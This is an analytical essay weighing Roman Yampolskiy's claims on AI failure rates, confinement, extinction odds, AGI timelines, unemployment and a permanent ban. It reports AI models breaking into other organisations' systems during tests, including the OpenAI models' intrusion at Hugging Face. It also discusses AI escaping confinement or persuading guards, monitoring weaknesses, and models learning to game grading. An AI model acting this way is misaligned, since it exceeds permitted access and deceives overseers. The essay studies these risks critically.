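One of the entries for 2016 is AlphaGo, a Go program of world-champion standard, losing a game to Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won the other four games, and the same paper lists its victory among the achievements of AI. The loss alone gives a poor idea of how well AlphaGo played, and the other entries give an equally poor idea of how well their systems worked. Yampolskiy chose them because something failed, and he gives no count of the systems in use or of the times they worked.

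He says that the timeline has an exponential trend. Three of the 16 entries predate 2010, and ten are from 2015 and 2016. But far more AI was in use by then, journalists were writing about it, and people on social media were more likely to remember a recent chatbot than a laboratory program from the 1970s. The number of reported failures can grow while the rate of failure per use falls. Fridman suggested aviation as a case where automation had significantly reduced crashes.

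"Failure" also covers everything from a silly form of address to a death. Yampolskiy told Fridman that accidents are always proportionate to what a system can do. A tic-tac-toe program loses a game it should have drawn, and a spell checker misspells a word. Capability does limit the damage a program can do, but his own list doesn't fit the rule, because harm also depends heavily on where people use a system. The entry that came closest to catastrophe is the false alarm of 1983, and the software behind it was far less capable than AlphaGo. It was dangerous because the Soviet Union relied on it to warn of nuclear attack, and the outcome depended on an officer who judged the alarm to be false.

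The word "eventually" has a mathematical basis. If a system has a probability p of failing at each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, the chance is about 63 percent after a million uses and over 99 percent after five million. Yampolskiy used this reasoning when he told Fridman that verification might get a system to 99.9 percent, but if it makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, people will still have a problem.

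The formula assumes that p stays the same. If the chance of failure were 1 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2 percent. p also has to be the chance of the failure that people are worried about. A spell checker is certain to make mistakes, but that does not make extinction more likely. Yampolskiy needs the probability of a failure from which nobody recovers, and his list has no example of one. Nobody would survive to record such a failure, so its absence from the list is not very reassuring.

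Companies that keep records can at least count how often their systems are used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three, a fourth discovered in the meantime, and nothing else as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. The lower rate mostly reflects transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to break into anything, so the higher rate is more relevant to confinement. But the first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one containing the fourth case. Even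 good records can give a misleading rate, and neither figure is the probability of a disaster.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI said that while it was evaluating its models, they had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification in September that he had published in 2012 on how AI would escape from any confinement, and that the incident was further evidence that his predictions were "spot on".

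Yampolskiy did expect escapes, and this one came from a leading laboratory. But he was more cautious in 2012 than he now remembers. He wrote that nobody had proved confinement hopeless, and he and Fox accepted it as a stopgap. One escape is also weak evidence that AI will escape *any* confinement. Because the prediction has no date, every breach supports it, but no number of years without one would count against it.

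Yampolskiy's 2012 argument concerned a superintelligence that could defeat good defences or persuade its guards to help. OpenAI's models were well short of that. This could support his argument, since a more capable machine should find it easier to escape. How much it does so depends on how good the defences were, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stresses that such models are especially capable of complex attacks when developers remove the safeguards against hacking.

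The aftermath fits his argument less well. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The two companies could then investigate together and repair their defences, which is the second chance Yampolskiy associates with ordinary cybersecurity.

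He has a better claim to foresight about testing, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. In 2016, he wrote that nobody could safely run a superintelligent program just to see how it performs. He told Hagens that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to deploy it, but that now the system may be dangerous during the test.

### Accidents as vaccines

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy compared accidents like this to vaccines, which make the body slightly sick so that it can handle the disease later. If an AI accident killed 12 people, he said, others would point out that everyone else was still here and that smoking kills more, and research would continue.

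Fridman disagreed. He thought a dramatic demonstration of danger would alert people, lead to regulation and prompt engineers to work on defences. He also expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to foresee the main risks. Yampolskiy compares small accidents to vaccines because he thinks they make people immune to the warning. But the comparison suits Fridman's view better, because a vaccine protects the body against the real disease, and small accidents that protected society in the same way would be useful.

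The weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure were a small test of this. Yampolskiy told Hagens that he would have expected such an event to scare people out of building anything more capable, but he also mentioned some "positive signs": the US government had banned a few models, perhaps 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had asked the government for a way to slow down, and at least two laboratories had paused their most advanced development for a couple of weeks. He did not show that the intrusion caused all of this. If it contributed, accidents have some effect on development, but a two-week pause is much closer to what he predicted than to the response Fridman hoped for.

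### METR's review

A developer can also try to estimate the danger from its current models without waiting for them to fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for several kinds of catastrophe. It rates the risk from misalignment as low, arguing that the models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm without anyone noticing, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

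METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

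Parts of this count against Yampolskiy. Reviewers who say a company cannot rule out misalignment are describing a lack of evidence, not a finding that its models are misaligned. They also judged only the models Anthropic had in July, so their findings cannot show that nobody will ever control a stronger one. And they found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring before any catastrophe, which gives the company a chance to fix them.

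Anthropic's main reason for calling the risk low is close to what Yampolskiy has said since 2016, that failures have been tolerable because the systems could not do much damage. This kind of safety lasts only until the models improve, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

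A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with AI that automates AI research, which Yampolskiy expects to lead to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data for the review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

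## Extinction odds, timelines and the call for a ban

METR was judging existing models, but Yampolskiy's best-known number concerns a machine that nobody has built, so he cannot have reached it by counting failures. He seems to have started using percentages in public statements in 2024. In his earlier writings, he went from hoping for a solution in 2011 to arguing in 2020 that there is none.

### Who said 99.9 percent

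On his podcast in June 2024, Lex Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who put the chance that AGI kills all humans at "99.99 and many more nines percent". Fridman then asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation in the next hundred years. Yampolskiy gave no number, replying that Fridman was really asking whether people could write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try and keep it bug-free for a century or more. Altchek reported in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* that Yampolskiy had told Fridman 99.9 percent within the next hundred years. Yampolskiy did not say that in the interview, and the figure in Fridman's introduction was higher.

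Both versions still circulate, with different conditions attached. *AI Risk Expert* (2026), a blog's summary of a podcast Yampolskiy recorded with Jack Neel, puts the chance of extinction at 99.99 percent once someone has created superintelligence. The headline of VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, from June 2026, omits that condition. In October, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) repeated the figure of 99.9 percent within a century. The University of Louisville, his employer, was more cautious. The introduction to its *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity* (2024) mentions only a "high probability" of immense harm.

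Yampolskiy has accepted the number when interviewers put it to him. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host Geoff Nielson asked whether 99.99 percent was missing a couple of nines, and he answered, "Keep adding nines." He explained that he kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his, and that each of them logically added another nine. But adding a nine, as in going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, cuts the chance of survival to a tenth. An independent danger does that only if it has at least a 90 percent chance of killing everyone by itself, so a weaker reason for worry adds less than a nine.

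Nielson also asked why the figure was not 100 percent. Yampolskiy said that one of his proofs might contain a mistake, and that there was a tiny chance people would be smart enough to stop at useful tools. A figure of 99.99 percent leaves a chance of one in 10,000 for the two possibilities together, which is very low even for a mistake in a proof alone. Yampolskiy had told Fridman that mathematicians have found errors in theorems accepted for hundreds of years, and his own case rests partly on analogies, which are easier to get wrong than theorems.

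In September 2026, Nate Hagens asked Yampolskiy on The Great Simplification whether he had changed his odds. Yampolskiy said that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the individual nines do not reflect any measurement. He repeated his comparison with a perpetual motion machine, for which anyone would put the odds at zero. On this account, the number applies only if people build a superintelligence, whereas he had told Nielson that the remainder included the chance that nobody builds one. Most newspaper readers probably also understood the number differently.

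### What the number requires

The probability that a superintelligence causes human extinction is the product of three probabilities: that people build one, that it escapes their control, and that it then kills everyone. Yampolskiy's impossibility argument concerns the second. If the first is 95 percent, the second 100 percent and the third 90 percent, the product is about 86 percent, which is high but well below his figure of 99.9 percent. For the product to reach 99.9 percent, each of the three must be at least 99.9 percent.

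He has said least about the third. In April 2026, Konstantin Kisin, a host of the podcast Triggernometry, asked him why a superintelligence would hurt people (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Yampolskiy answered that it would not need to hate anyone. It might freeze the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, or turn the planet into fuel for a journey to another galaxy. It might also want to stop people from building a rival. He called the first two examples "hypotheticals which are not grounded in anything", and said his point was that such a machine has no built-in concern for people.

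That is a good reason to expect danger. But when Kisin then suggested that the machine might keep people as well-fed pets, Yampolskiy said this could happen and would be one of the better outcomes. He also worries about "suffering risks", in which people stay alive and wish they were dead. Any chance that people survive, in whatever condition, lowers the probability of extinction. And since he holds that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, it is hard to see how he could be 99.9 percent sure that it will cause human extinction.

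With a time limit of a hundred years, one can use the formula for repeated risks to calculate the yearly risk that would produce a given total. The yearly figures here are illustrations and do not come from Yampolskiy.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Risk over 100 years |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent, halving every ten years | about 18 percent |
| 1 percent | about 63 percent |
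| 6.7 percent | 99.9 percent |

The total therefore reaches 99.9 percent only if the yearly risk is high and never falls for long. If people learned to reduce it, even slowly, the total would be much lower, as the second row shows. Yampolskiy, however, expects the danger to arrive with superintelligence rather than at a steady yearly rate. He told Fridman that the machine might then spend a decade gathering resources before it acted.

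He has sometimes been much more definite. He told Hagens that at a conference on climate change he had compared the hundred years that warming might take to kill people with AI, which "will happen in two, three years." This is a far stronger claim than the one about the century, because a steady risk of 6.7 percent a year gives only about a 19 percent chance of extinction within three years. If his claim is wrong, that will be clear by the end of 2029.

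Other experts give lower odds. Fridman said the engineers he talks to mostly put the risk between 1 and 20 percent. Altchek cites Elon Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent and a figure of 5 percent from a survey of 2,700 AI researchers. These estimates date from 2024 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. They are also for a different question from the one Yampolskiy described to Hagens. A researcher who thinks superintelligence will probably never exist can give 5 percent and still agree with him about what would happen if it did.

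Paul Christiano's more recent warning is closer to Yampolskiy's. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He spoke of takeover, which need not mean extinction, and he gave no percentage. His reason also differs from Yampolskiy's. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Researchers can look for that problem in existing models and try to fix it. Christiano's warning therefore supports Yampolskiy's alarm but not his claim that no fix is possible.

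### When AGI will arrive

Yampolskiy's dates are easier to check than his odds, though he has mostly taken the dates from prediction markets and company heads. In June 2024, he told Fridman that he did not know for sure when AGI would come, but that the prediction-market forecast was 2026. In 2025, he told the podcast The Diary of a CEO that it would probably come by 2027, as reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*. In April 2026, he told Triggernometry that 2030 was "somewhat conservative" and that it could be a year or two away. In September, he told Hagens that recursive self-improvement could start around 2027, and that he did not know how long it would then take to "fully blow up".

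The predicted date for AGI has moved from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 in a little under two years. Nielson joked that superintelligence might always be two years away. That is a bit unfair, because the predicted wait has also become shorter.

Only the 2026 date has arrived, and whether the prediction was right depends on how AGI is defined. Yampolskiy told Fridman that, averaged over common human tasks, the systems of 2024 were already smarter than the average person. By that definition, AGI had arrived before he gave the date. The usual definition, which he also gave Fridman, is stricter. One measure of how far AI is from meeting it is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3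 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

By the usual definition of AGI, then, the prediction markets of 2024 put its arrival too early. But Fridman said in the same conversation that AGI was still far away and that the methods of the time did not seem to support systems that act on their own. The date Yampolskiy took from the markets has held up much better than Fridman's view.

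The forecast about self-improvement will be harder to score. Yampolskiy told Hagens that the laboratories already have something like a junior researcher, which can write code, run experiments and test designs for a new model. Nobody has agreed when such help becomes recursive self-improvement, so in 2027 he and his critics could disagree about whether a laboratory had reached it.

### Ninety-nine percent unemployment

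On The Diary of a CEO, Yampolskiy also warned that AI could leave "99%" of workers unemployed by 2030. According to Entrepreneur, he argued that AGI would first take over most work done on a computer, then humanoid robots would take over most physical work, leaving only jobs that people want another human to do. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying of this automation, "That is not even a question if it's possible," and reports his prediction that people would gain 60 to 80 free hours a week. In 2024, he had told Fridman, "We're not losing 10% of jobs. We're losing all jobs", but gave no date.

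When he talked to Nielson, Yampolskiy separated the claim about what machines will be able to do from the claim about what employers will do with them. He said AT&T had video calls in the 1970s but almost nobody used them until decades later, so a new capability does not immediately spread to every workplace. He thought robots were perhaps five years behind software. In April 2026, he told Triggernometry that physical work would take about three years longer than computer work. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, capable robots would follow in 2030 or 2031, leaving employers no time to buy and install them before his deadline.

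The rise in the *Remote Labor Index* from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year is the kind of progress Yampolskiy expected, but employment has so far changed much less. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This fits what Yampolskiy told Nielson about his own department, where internships for computer science students had dropped by about 47 percent in a year. It is a serious problem for people starting out, but the researchers found no widespread displacement. It is too early to judge a forecast for 2030, but the evidence suggests he was right that adoption can lag behind capability, as it did with the video phone, and that his date ignores this lag.

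### From a pause to a permanent ban

In 2012, Yampolskiy wrote that a ban on AI research would not work. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems, as society had done with other dangerous technologies. By 2024, the public debate was about a pause, and Fridman asked Yampolskiy whether he favoured a six-month pause or a complete stop.

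Yampolskiy answered that a pause should last until developers had certain capabilities, rather than for a fixed time. They would have to be able to explain how a system works, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, verify it, control it and give it unambiguous instructions. If he was right that they never would, the pause would become a permanent ban.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement contains the same idea. Its signatories call for a prohibition on superintelligence that is "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. In June 2026, VladTV still described Yampolskiy as advocating a moratorium until adequate safety measures exist. Three months later, he told Hagens, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

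Yampolskiy believes that nobody can ever solve the problem, so for him a ban that lasts until somebody does is the same as a permanent ban. People who find his proofs unconvincing can still support the conditional ban, which gives researchers a reason to keep trying. A permanent ban makes sense only to people who accept the impossibility argument or who would not want a superintelligence even if it were safe.

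### Racing and cheating

Yampolskiy rejects the usual objection that China will build superintelligence first if the United States stops. He called it "the dumbest argument ever" when Kisin raised it, and compared it to killing all your friends because someone else might do it. He said an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever made it. He told Hagens that this should persuade leaders who care only about power, because neither the Chinese Communist Party nor President Trump would still be in charge once a machine was more capable than all of humanity.

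This argument is stronger than it may look because it changes the incentives in the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and both end up worse off. Yampolskiy himself describes the competition between laboratories this way. But if superintelligence kills its own maker, a country gains nothing by secretly building it, so even a selfish leader who believed Yampolskiy would have no reason to cheat.

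Kisin replied that AI will be a powerful weapon on the way to superintelligence, and Yampolskiy granted that this made sense as long as AI remains a tool below human level. Each country would then want to get as close to superintelligence as it could without reaching it. But Yampolskiy also thinks nobody can tell beforehand where that threshold is, since a system might become superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run and nobody would notice until the tests at the end. Two governments could therefore believe everything he says and still build superintelligence by accident.

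Accepting that AI is dangerous may not stop someone from building it. Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that Musk used to warn that AI was "summoning a demon" and paid for safety research. According to Yampolskiy, Musk then realised that he was failing to stop the others and decided that his own project might as well be the one to succeed. Yampolskiy calls this reasoning dumb, yet Musk had accepted the danger early. Yampolskiy is more hopeful about China, whose government he suspects would hold back if the United States signalled that it was not racing. He reasons that China's politicians are scientists and engineers rather than lawyers, and that Chinese researchers could not hold talks with American ones, as they do, without official approval. These are reasons to try for an agreement, though a government commits itself to very little by approving such talks.

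Any agreement would also need enforcement. In 2024, Yampolskiy told Fridman that regulators had no meaningful way to monitor training runs in progress, and that limits on model size were "security theater". He argued that computing gets cheaper every year, so a project that needed a trillion dollars then might need a million in a few years, and eventually "any kid in the garage" could train a dangerous model. He still supported regulation, because red tape slows companies down and moves money from computers to lawyers.

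When Hagens asked in 2026 whether people could stop at simpler tools, Yampolskiy said, "Not doing things is very easy." That is true of one person, but a ban has to work for everybody. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, a permanent ban has to hold without one failure for as long as people can build computers, even as superintelligence becomes cheaper to build. This is the standard of the "perpetual safety machine", which he says no software can meet, and there is no obvious reason why a treaty should do better. He could fairly answer that a ban that fails after fifty years still gains fifty years, but then he is defending a long delay, and other ways of gaining time deserve the same credit.

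### What narrow AI would give up

Yampolskiy would let AI development continue, but he proposes that developers choose one problem at a time, such as protein folding or a particular cancer, and train a system to work only on that problem. A person would then decide how to use the system. Yampolskiy told Hagens that such a system could be superhuman at its one job and still leave people in charge.

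This would keep many of the medical and scientific benefits, but not the economic ones that investors are paying for. Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that free labour, mental and physical, might be worth $10 trillion a year, and that this justifies the companies' valuations. Narrow tools would make workers more productive without replacing them. He accepts the loss, and given his forecast for employment, many workers would welcome it. People could also still use narrow tools to do harm. He told Nielson that someone might use AI to develop a new virus, and a system trained only on biology would be well suited to that.

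The hardest part is deciding which systems are narrow. Yampolskiy admitted to Nielson that the line gets "fuzzy" with large neural networks, and that a sufficiently advanced narrow system might develop more general abilities or be easy to repurpose. He proposes restricting the training data, because a model that has seen only chess is very unlikely to be able to do synthetic biology. Inspectors could check the data before training starts, which is an advantage over rules about capabilities that nobody can predict. But developers train ordinary chatbots on as much of the internet as they can get, so the rule would also stop new versions of the general-purpose assistants that hundreds of millions of people already use.
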